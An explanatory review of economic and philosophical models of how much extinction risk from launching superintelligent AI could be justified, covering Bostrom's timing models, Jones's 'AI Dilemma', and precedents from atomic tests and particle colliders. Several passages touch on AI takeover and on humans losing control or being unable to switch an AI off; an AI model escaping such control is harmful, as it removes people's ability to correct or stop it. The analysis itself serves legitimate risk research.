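The developer in these models knows how risky its system is, but in a further version it doesn't. The risk when the AGI is completed is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and the developer runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

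Even these weak tests help, and they can favour speed as well as caution. In one scenario, the best policy without tests is to launch after 1.3 years at an average risk of 20.2%. With tests, the average wait rises to 3.2 years and the risk falls to 17.3%. In another, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the developer can launch early when the system keeps passing. The earlier launch can be worth the added risk because people die every day the developer waits. Bostrom says tests have this value only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

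### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says in a footnote that its probability of doom can mean, more generally, the expected share of humanity that dies when the AI is launched. In the discussion of the paper, a reader applied this to its simplest calculation. The reader imagined a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Each person's prospects are the same as in a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, so the two launches have the same value in the calculation, yet almost everyone would find the mass killing abhorrent.

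The reader added that the original gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it will probably leave nobody alive. If 3% of people survive, they can have children and carry on what they value.

Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It ignores diminishing value and how the benefits are shared, so the paper goes on to other models. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and letting technology advance. A lottery in which most people die while a few live for centuries also produces a very unequal result, which some people object to even when everyone had the same chance.

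The reader answered that the same comparison works against the later models, with a different percentage. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then under the first timing model, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%. For the people alive at the time, that is equivalent to killing about a third of them so that the rest can live longer.

The distinction between killing and letting technology advance helps a government deciding whether to permit AI more than a developer deciding whether to launch one, because a developer who launches a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone is imposing that risk on other people. The comparison doesn't prove that the acceptable risk is zero, since people routinely accept small risks of death for large benefits, even though killing one person in a million for certain would also be abhorrent. It does show that life expectancy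 alone can't settle the question, and that the gap is widest when the risk is high.

### People's wish that the world go on

Even someone who counts only the interests of existing people may have to consider the future, because existing people care about it. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that besides healthy years for themselves, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they can understand.

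Bostrom answered that grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but younger people may want an earlier one to save their parents, so he expected the two concerns roughly to cancel out. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end was a separate matter, and said it belonged in the analysis he had put off. He also said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He saw it as one part of a more complex morality, and thought people could study that part separately before combining it with the others.

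Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this unconvincing because the paper often states its conclusions without the condition. For example, it calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only on one moral view. He suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. He was confident that nearly all of them would call it a catastrophe, though no existing person would lose a year of life. He also pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled the survival of the species on a remote chance of immortality.

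Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on amenities for people today than on nuclear waste or the climate, and they leave debts to later generations. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest terms, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka accepted that people care less about the future than about the present, but said this is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out.

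Both sides can be right about this evidence, and a small concern for the future is enough to change how long people would choose to wait. One reader recalculated the first timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely selfish people would wait 8 months and have a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and have a life expectancy of about 1,008 years. The longer wait would cut the risk by about two-thirds, from about 19% to 6%.

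This is a serious weakness in the case for an early launch, because moving the launch date away from the selfish optimum barely changes a person's own expected benefit. Someone who expects to live for a thousand years if the AI works loses little from a decade's delay, yet that delay greatly affects the chance that anyone survives. But the reader's calculation assumes that safety work keeps succeeding at the same rate for 11 years. If progress stopped, people would gain nothing from their sacrifice.

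### Who consents to the operation?

Another difficulty with the surgical comparison is that a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may go too far, since it would amount to a ban. But he considers it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before "the most momentous action ever in the history of humanity".

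Häggström doubts that Bostrom's models describe what such a majority wants. If ordinary people were asked what risk of being killed by an AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would reject the question in disbelief rather than name 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender could say that people are confused about their own interests and that the models describe what they would want if they thought more clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism, which he accepts in some forms but not when it might kill everyone. His prediction is a guess, since he offers no survey, but it fits the caution people show about much smaller risks.

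Häggström also worries about how people will use Bostrom's paper. Bostrom can tell critics that he is only exploring one moral view, while readers come away thinking that speed is desirable. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which analyses they publish first and which they leave for a future that may never arrive. He is 58 and says he worries about being killed by an AI before he turns 65, which shows that an older person doesn't have to want an early launch.

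In response to a similar complaint from Kulveit, Bostrom said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. People can likewise study how different choices about AI would affect various interests without deciding who ought to choose. He expects the decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and he wants to help people judge which way to push it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle what a developer should do if most people would refuse the operation. Unlike a patient who declines surgery, those who refuse would undergo it along with everyone else.

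### When a pause never ends

A temporary delay is unrecoverable for the people who die during it, but humanity can make up for it later. A permanent delay could meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom worries that a moratorium might last forever without anyone choosing that. People might postpone the launch each time the date arrives, as a swimmer puts off getting into cold water. Each new generation of leaders might also be fairly young and healthy, and so have its own reasons to delay.

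Following the models' stopping rule would not lead to endless delay, although one reader suspected that rerunning the models each year would keep giving the same three-year wait. If the recommended wait is three years today and safety work goes as expected, it will be two years next year, because the risk will be lower. If safety work stalls, the rule is to launch sooner, since there is less to gain from waiting.

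Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends, and enforcing a worldwide ban might require an oppressive state. He is more favourable to a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, much shorter than most of the waits in his tables for risks of 20% or more. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

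Critics in the discussion answered that several of these describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also cover chips and algorithms. One also questioned whether humanity would give up superintelligence forever, since even a totalitarian government would probably collapse eventually. People can repeal even a very long ban while they are alive and able to do so, but they can't reverse extinction. A mistaken ban is therefore easier to recover from than a mistaken launch, though not for the people who die before the ban is repealed.

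## How much risk could the benefits of AI justify?

In its life-expectancy argument, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts the benefits of AI mostly in extra years of life. A safe AI might also make people much richer. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. The 2023 working paper version has two models. In the first, society can run a dangerous AI for as long as it likes and then turn it off. In the second, society must either adopt the AI permanently or never use it.

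### Running a dangerous AI for a limited time

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. Society chooses T to make this as large as possible:

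e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is the utility of a year of life with consumption c, and being dead has a utility of zero.

Running the AI for one more year gains g, a percentage of consumption. It costs δ multiplied by the value of a year of life. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The numerator is the utility of being alive for the year. The denominator is the utility the year's consumption would provide if every dollar added only as much as the last one. For the United States, he uses a value of a statistical life of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, about six times the $40,000 an average American consumes annually, so v is about 6.

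If g is 10% and δ is 1%, another year of AI costs the average American 1% of 6, which is 6% of a year's consumption, and gains 10%. Society should therefore start. It should stop when the cost has risen to equal the gain, which happens when

v(c) = g/δ

With these numbers, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The rule doesn't depend on population size or the discount rate, because everyone who would be richer in a future year would also lose that year if humanity died out.

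### Why richer people should accept less risk

As people get richer, an extra dollar does less for them, while a year of life is at least as good as before. They should therefore be willing to give up more dollars for the year. How quickly v rises depends on relative risk aversion, γ, the measure of how fast extra money loses value. If today's average American consumption counts as 1, and v is 6 at that level, two of the cases are:

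- With γ = 1 (log utility), u(c) = 6 + ln c and v(c) = 6 + ln c.
- With γ = 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c and v(c) = 7c − 1.

Doubling consumption raises v from 6 to about 6.7 in the first case and to 13 in the second. These are Jones's results when the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction:

| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Years to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
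|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

A 55-fold rise is about as large as the gap between the United States and the poorest countries today. People with log utility should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to get it, while those with γ = 2 should stop after four and a half years. At γ = 1.5, which is within the usual range of estimates, the same formula gives about eight years and a total risk of 8%.

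If the yearly risk is 2%, nobody in the table should turn the AI on, because they would lose the equivalent of 12% of a year's consumption in the first year and gain only 10%. The dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. For log utility, the advice therefore changes from accepting a 33% chance of extinction to accepting none when the yearly risk rises by less than one percentage point. No one can currently estimate the danger of a future AI that precisely.

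Log utility also implies, strangely, that society should accept more total risk when the AI is safer per year. If the yearly risk is 0.5%, society should run the AI for 140 years, until consumption is about 1.2 million times today's level, and the total risk rises to 50%. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk that society should accept approaches 63%. People who were already billionaires would be risking their lives to become richer, which is a good reason to doubt log utility at such levels of wealth. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 0.5%, society should stop after 11 years, at a total risk of about 5%.

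#### People with less to lose

Jones points out that poor people should be more willing to take the gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. At a yearly risk of 2%, the average American should refuse, but someone with log utility who consumes less than about $14,700 a year should accept. With γ = 2, that threshold rises to about $34,000. A decision made for the whole world could therefore differ from one based on the value Americans place on their lives.

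However, the model is hard to apply to the very poor. With γ = 2, utility is negative, meaning life is worse than death, for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and they plainly don't see their lives that way. Jones chose the curve to fit the average American, so it isn't reliable at much lower levels of consumption.

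### What infinite wealth is worth

In the second model, society decides once whether to adopt an AI permanently. Adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, also called δ. If U₀ is total welfare without the AI and U₁ is total welfare with it, society should adopt when (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀. The highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

This model assumes that, without the AI, ordinary progress still raises consumption by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. It discounts future years at an effective rate of 2% a year, which is the 1% death rate plus 1% for impatience after allowing for births.

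With γ = 2, a year of life has a utility of 6 today. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5 and multiplying consumption by ten raises it to 6.9, but no amount of consumption can raise it above 7, so economists call this utility function *bounded*. If consumption would otherwise never grow, people should accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of death to go from 6 to 7. Ordinary growth will take them part of the way anyway, so the acceptable risk is lower.

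Without the AI, the discounted years add up to 325. If the AI raises growth to 10%, the total is 341.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If the AI makes consumption infinite immediately, the total is 350 and the highest acceptable risk is 7.1%. Stanford GSB Insights (2024) quotes Jones as saying that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity", his term for the infinite case. With γ = 2, 10% growth brings two-thirds of the benefit of infinite consumption.

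If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit. Infinite consumption is then infinitely good, and society should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones calls this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

#### Two calculations with very different answers

*The Economics of p(doom)* contains a similar calculation, in which the acceptable risk is far lower when utility is bounded. Its planner chooses between 1.75% growth without AI and 30% growth with it, and discounts the future at 3% a year. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% with log utility, but only 0.28% with γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% with γ = 2.

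Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value of life, not from risk aversion. The paper measures consumption in multiples of what people need to survive, and its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. On a bounded utility curve, this puts people so close to the upper limit that growth is almost worthless to them. Changing only the value of a year of life to Jones's six years of consumption gives these results:

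| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Value of a year of life implied by *The Economics of p(doom)*, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk with that value | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At $40,000 a year, the last row of the table implies that people would pay nearly $1.9 billion for one more year of life. Nobody's behavior supports that, so the very low limits are weak evidence that growth can't justify any risk. Jones's figure at least comes from choices people make about risk, although those risks are small.

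The same paper also covers the case where extinction is certain and only its timing varies. With log utility, the planner would accept human extinction 42 years after an AI takeover in exchange for 30% growth until then. With γ = 1.5, extinction would have to be at least 196 years away. At a 3% discount rate, a year of life 42 years from now counts for less than a third as much as a year today, so the planner gives up humanity's long-term future for relatively little in return.

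### When the AI also extends lives

An AI that can increase growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. In the second model, Jones considers an AI that halves the death rate to 0.5% a year, raising life expectancy to 200 years. His working paper gives these limits on the acceptable risk:

| Relative risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
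|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

(In his slides from August 2025, Jones summarises the limit without medical progress as 2% or less for γ of 2 or 3, which is lower than the working paper's figure for γ = 2.)

Longer lives make such a difference because they are "in the same units" as the risk of death. A person who is already rich gains little from more consumption but can still benefit from more years of life. A summary of Jones's lecture at Princeton by Markus' Academy (2023) describes this as trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives for consumption. Halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26% at γ = 2 even if the AI did not raise growth.

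Someone who cares only about their own life and discounts it by 1% a year would get the same 26% limit, so the figure doesn't depend on counting people not yet born. But it assumes that refusing the AI means giving up the medical progress forever.

#### Counting more people

To give the future more weight, Jones lowers the rate that combines impatience and births from 1% to −0.45%. The effect on the highest acceptable risk depends on whether the AI extends lives. If the AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, the highest acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If the AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

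The 91% comes from adding up a very long future. If the birth rate stays the same, a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Lowering the death rate by half a point cuts the effective discount rate from 0.55% a year without the AI to 0.05% with it. The future with the AI therefore gets about 11 times as much weight. Jones shows that a large risk can be justified even without faster population growth. If the number of births is fixed, doubling everyone's lifespan also doubles the population, and a society that valued every year of life equally should accept up to a 50% risk to achieve this.

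Both examples give every additional person or year of life full value, however many there already are. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), calculates that if AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52% when every additional person counts fully, 36% when welfare depends on the logarithm of population, and 8% when the value of additional people diminishes even faster. Economists have evidence about how people value extra money, but almost none about how the value of humanity depends on its size, so the high limits for longtermists rest on a philosophical assumption.

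### What people could have without taking the risk

In the first model, consumption stops growing when society turns the AI off. This makes the AI look better than it is, since the US economy has grown about 2% per person a year for 150 years without it. Ordinary growth reduces what the AI adds and raises the value of the future that extinction would destroy.

Let ordinary growth be g₀ and the discount rate be ρ, and let growth and risk arrive year by year. With log utility, society should now stop when

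v(c) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ

In the main example, with 10% growth with AI, 2% ordinary growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right-hand side falls from 10 to 8. With a 4% discount rate, society should run the AI for 15 years instead of 40, and the total risk falls from 33% to 14%. With a 2% discount rate, it should stop after 10 years. With a 1% discount rate, it should never start, because people that patient can wait for ordinary growth to make them very rich.

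In this example, a society with γ = 2 should start the AI only if it discounts the future by more than 7% a year. Ordinary growth matters less if the AI is much more productive. If the AI brought 30% growth and the discount rate were 2%, taking ordinary growth into account would shorten the time people should run it from 5 years to 2.4 with γ = 2, and from 80 years to 70 with log utility.

#### A pause for safety work

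The limits in the second model apply to a choice between adopting the AI now and never adopting it. Society may also be able to pause while researchers make the AI safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until nobody can lower the risk further, and writes that calculations like his would apply then.

The option to pause can greatly change the answer. Suppose an AI would raise growth to 10% but has a 4% risk of causing extinction. With γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%, so society should adopt the AI if the alternative is never having it. But if safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year while the economy grows at 2%, society should wait about 11 years, until the risk is about 1.3%. The pause more than doubles the AI's expected benefit.

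The change is even larger for people with log utility. They should accept a 33% risk if they have to choose now or never, but if they can wait for the risk to fall, they should wait about 17 years, until it is 6%.

Waiting is worthwhile only if safety improves quickly enough. For the AI with a 4% risk and γ = 2, society should launch immediately if safety work lowers the risk by less than about 3% a year, because the growth lost in each year of delay would then outweigh the gain in safety.

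#### Is life without AI safe?

The comparison becomes more favourable to AI if humanity is in danger without it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise earlier models for assuming that a society is perfectly safe if it stops developing technology. If any dangerous technology already exists, new technology can help people find solutions sooner, and growth makes them more willing to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

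In Jones's second model, even a small existing danger can justify taking more risk with AI. If humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year without the AI, and the AI would remove that risk, the highest acceptable risk from the AI at γ = 2 roughly doubles, from 4.9% to 9.6%. The higher limit would not apply to an AI that also made biological weapons easier to build, if that left people with as much risk as before, or more, as it might.

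### What the models leave out

Jones chose the yearly risks of 1% and 2% to illustrate the tradeoff, and describes them as "completely made up". His second model instead calculates the highest risk that society should accept, but someone still has to estimate the actual risk and compare the two. The 10% growth rate is deliberately generous. He thinks AI is most likely to be dangerous in the worlds where it greatly raises living standards, so a developer can't combine an optimistic growth rate with the low risk of a world where AI achieves little. Stanford GSB Insights reports that he doesn't regard any of his results as predictions or recommendations.

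Neither model counts a permanent loss of human control as a loss if people stay alive and rich, and neither does the life-expectancy calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The first model also relies on people being able to turn the AI off after the chosen number of years, which they couldn't do if they had lost control of it.

Both models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people see these as different, and that their view could lead to lower limits. In the main example, the extinction risk from the first year of AI is as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption, and the benefit is a gain of 10%. If people thought extinction was twice as bad as the deaths alone, the loss would be 12%, and even people with log utility should never turn the AI on.

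## Does the reasoning hold when the probability is tiny or unknown?

Most of the examples so far have involved risks of 1% or more. Physicists have had to decide whether to run experiments when the chance of destroying the world might have been one in a million, one in a billion or zero, and nobody could be sure which. They disagreed about whether it makes sense to multiply such a small probability by such an enormous loss.

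### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb, and Edward Teller suggested that it might make the air hot enough for pairs of nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Air is mostly nitrogen, so the energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, went to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton.

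In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled checking the idea and finding it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced.

The reaction could spread only if it produced energy faster than it lost it. In a 1946 report, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would radiate away. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they used an estimate that was probably too high. Wiescher reports in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* that the losses exceeded the gains, but the ratio of losses to gains shrank as the temperature rose. It fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, which no bomb then under consideration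 could reach. In the 1950s, Alex Zucker measured the fusion rate with a new cyclotron and confirmed Teller's estimate.

The report came a year after the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945. Bethe said the physicists had settled the question before the test. But even in 1946 they didn't claim to have ruled out every possibility. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. They didn't estimate how large that probability was.

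### Where "three in a million" comes from

The number people usually quote comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck had interviewed Compton, and by her account he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than three in a million. The calculated chance, she reported, was slightly lower.

Kent found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure. In 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Bethe as saying that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". It also raises doubts about the interview, because many of Compton's quotes repeat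 his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

Kent nevertheless thinks that Compton probably did give Buck the number, because he never corrected her article. If so, it is evidence of how much risk one senior official thought he could accept, and not of how much risk there was. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. (AI researchers have since named a proposed risk measure, the Compton constant, after him.)

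The case for taking any risk also changed during the war. The physicists had hurried because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test. Someone who believed the risk was three in a million should have reconsidered after the surrender whether the test was worth it.

### A collider and 120 expected deaths

A similar question came up in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The machine would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some members of the public worried that it could destroy the Earth, so the laboratory asked four physicists to investigate.

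Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possible disasters in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. One was a black hole, which they dismissed because gravity in RHIC's collisions would be about ten billion trillion times weaker than the nuclear force. Another was a change in the structure of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have already produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions whose effects would have reached us, and space is still intact. RHIC would add only about 200 billion more.

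Jaffe and colleagues spent most of their effort on *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain a type of particle called a strange quark. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract an ordinary nucleus, convert it into more strange matter, and repeat the process until it had consumed the planet. This would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps to last long enough, their stable form to be negatively charged, and the collider to be able to make them. They considered each condition unlikely. They also noted that cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

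A second group used supernovae to estimate the risk. If collisions in space produced dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside stars and blow them up, so astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". Their main result was that the chance of disaster over the machine's planned ten years was below 1 in 50 million.

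Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone was not reassuring, because with 6 billion people alive it amounts to 120 expected deaths. Jaffe and colleagues derived several limits from the Moon, and the most cautious, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths. Kent thought that the US government would never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that most people would tolerate fewer than about ten deaths.

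He also caught a mistake in how the second group described its result. Dar and colleagues had said RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. At the highest yearly risk their limit allows, 1 in 500 million, the chance of destroying the Earth during that time is about 63%.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. The Moon's survival shows that the risk is below a certain level but not how far below, and Kent accepted that the risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct. Jaffe and colleagues thought the theoretical arguments were enough without evidence from the Moon, but in their first draft they had called some of the weaker limits comfortable. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, says they changed position in the next version, declining to decide what risk would be acceptable.

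Alvaro De Rujula, who co-wrote the second study, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But insurers and safety regulators routinely use this kind of expected-value calculation for small probabilities of large losses, so he would have needed a reason why it stops working when the loss is the entire population.

Kent's own limit on risk is extremely strict. He started from British rules for nuclear waste, which required operators to keep the risk of accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people below about 1 in a million a year. He scaled this up to the world's population and got a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, which fell to 1 in 10²² when he counted future generations. By comparison, he put the natural risk of a collision with a 10-kilometre asteroid at 1 in 100 million a year. He conceded that a limit like his ignores the benefits of an experiment,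 which might include discoveries that save lives.

### Posner's calculation

Richard Posner, the judge whose $600 trillion price for human extinction came up earlier, did try to include the benefits. *The Black Hole Case* goes through his numbers. He assumed that RHIC would produce $2.1 billion in benefits and cost $1.7 billion, and that it had a 1-in-10-million chance of destroying the world in each of ten years. He discounted the $600 trillion to $500 trillion. The total risk is then about one in a million, so the expected loss is $0.5 billion and the result is

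2.1 − 1.7 − 0.5 = −$0.1 billion

By this calculation, Brookhaven should not have run the collider. But small changes to the assumptions reverse the answer. If the benefits are $3.0 billion and extinction costs $180 trillion, there is a gain of about $1.1 billion. The next table keeps Posner's benefits and costs but changes the probability and the price of extinction:

| Probability over ten years | Price of extinction | Expected loss | Net result |
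|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's assumption, 1 in 1 million | $500 trillion | $0.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Limit from supernovae, 1 in 50 million | $500 trillion | $0.01 billion | +$0.39 billion |
| Limit from supernovae, 1 in 50 million | $60,000 trillion ($10 million a life) | $1.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| Most cautious limit from the Moon, 1 in 100,000 | $500 trillion | $5 billion | −$4.6 billion |

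The second and third rows explain much of the disagreement between Kent and the physicists he criticised. At Posner's price, 120 expected deaths cost $10 million, a small part of a collider's budget. At the prices governments use for road safety, the same deaths cost three times what the experiment was worth.

Posner's probability was an assumption, and the benefits of basic physics are nearly as hard to estimate. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) agrees that such risks deserve more attention but finds that Posner "develops his proposed framework thinly and applies it unevenly". Parson thinks the book's more persuasive parts rest on separate arguments about each danger and depend little on the general method.

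Some physicists rejected the exercise. Gary Feldman of Harvard told The Harvard Crimson that the strangelet risk was so close to zero that "risk-benefit analysis is not helpful". *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) questions what a chance of 1 in 5 million could mean for a law of nature. Either strangelets can destroy the Earth or they can't, and chance doesn't determine which. This is true, but as Bostrom argued about the first atomic bomb, a decision has to rest on what people know at the time. Feldman's point is harder to dismiss, because a risk of 1 in 10³⁰ would be negligible even at the highest price in the table. The dispute is about whether anyone can know that the risk is that small.

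RHIC started in 2000 and, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), ran longer than the planned ten years. Its safe operation is very little evidence against a risk as small as the one Posner assumed. A series of safe AI launches is likewise very little evidence against a risk that small.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

The Large Hadron Collider caused another round of worry in 2008, this time mainly about black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference, put the probability of disaster below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Nobody would worry about a risk that small if the estimate were right. But a physicist who made a mistake in the argument might produce the same number for a dangerous machine.

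Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. An expert who calculates a probability of disaster is really calculating the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

where the vertical bar means "if". Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks disaster is unlikely, and puts that at one in a thousand too. The probability of disaster is then

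0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times higher than in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the number of expected deaths rises from 6.5 to about 6,500. The report's figure hardly affects the result. If the experts had calculated one in a trillion, the answer would still be about one in a million.

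#### How often are careful arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on error rates. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, though they know a mistake can kill. The supernova argument for RHIC had about 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

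Physicists have also made serious mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. These scientists worked at Los Alamos, where physicists had ruled out igniting the atmosphere. An error of that size would have mattered if the Trinity test had come close to the temperature at which the safety margin fell to 1.6.

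The safety argument for RHIC relied on the Earth and the stars having survived cosmic rays for so long. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw that nobody had noticed. Even if planets were often destroyed, the only people able to look at the evidence would be on surviving planets, and they would all see a long history of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using the age of the Earth compared with other planets, and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

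The arguments about black holes changed more often, as *The Black Hole Case* recounts. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC could if space had extra dimensions. By 2003 the main argument was that any black hole would evaporate at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of evaporation theory questioned it. A 2008 safety study therefore added an argument from old, dense stars, which have survived although cosmic rays should have produced the same kind of black hole inside them.

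#### What the formula can't supply

Error rates give some indication of how often arguments are flawed but almost none of the chance of disaster when one is, and the total risk depends just as much on that chance. In the example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster gives a total risk of one in a million. If the reader had chosen one in a billion instead, the possible flaw would have added almost nothing to the risk. Most flawed arguments for safety are probably about things that are safe anyway, as the RHIC case suggests.

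Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate, so they ask how low it has to be. Suppose that people should accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety argument has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it is flawed must then be below 0.15%. They thought it would be bold to assume this without a further argument. A physicist who considers Earth-destroying black holes absurd on general grounds might disagree.

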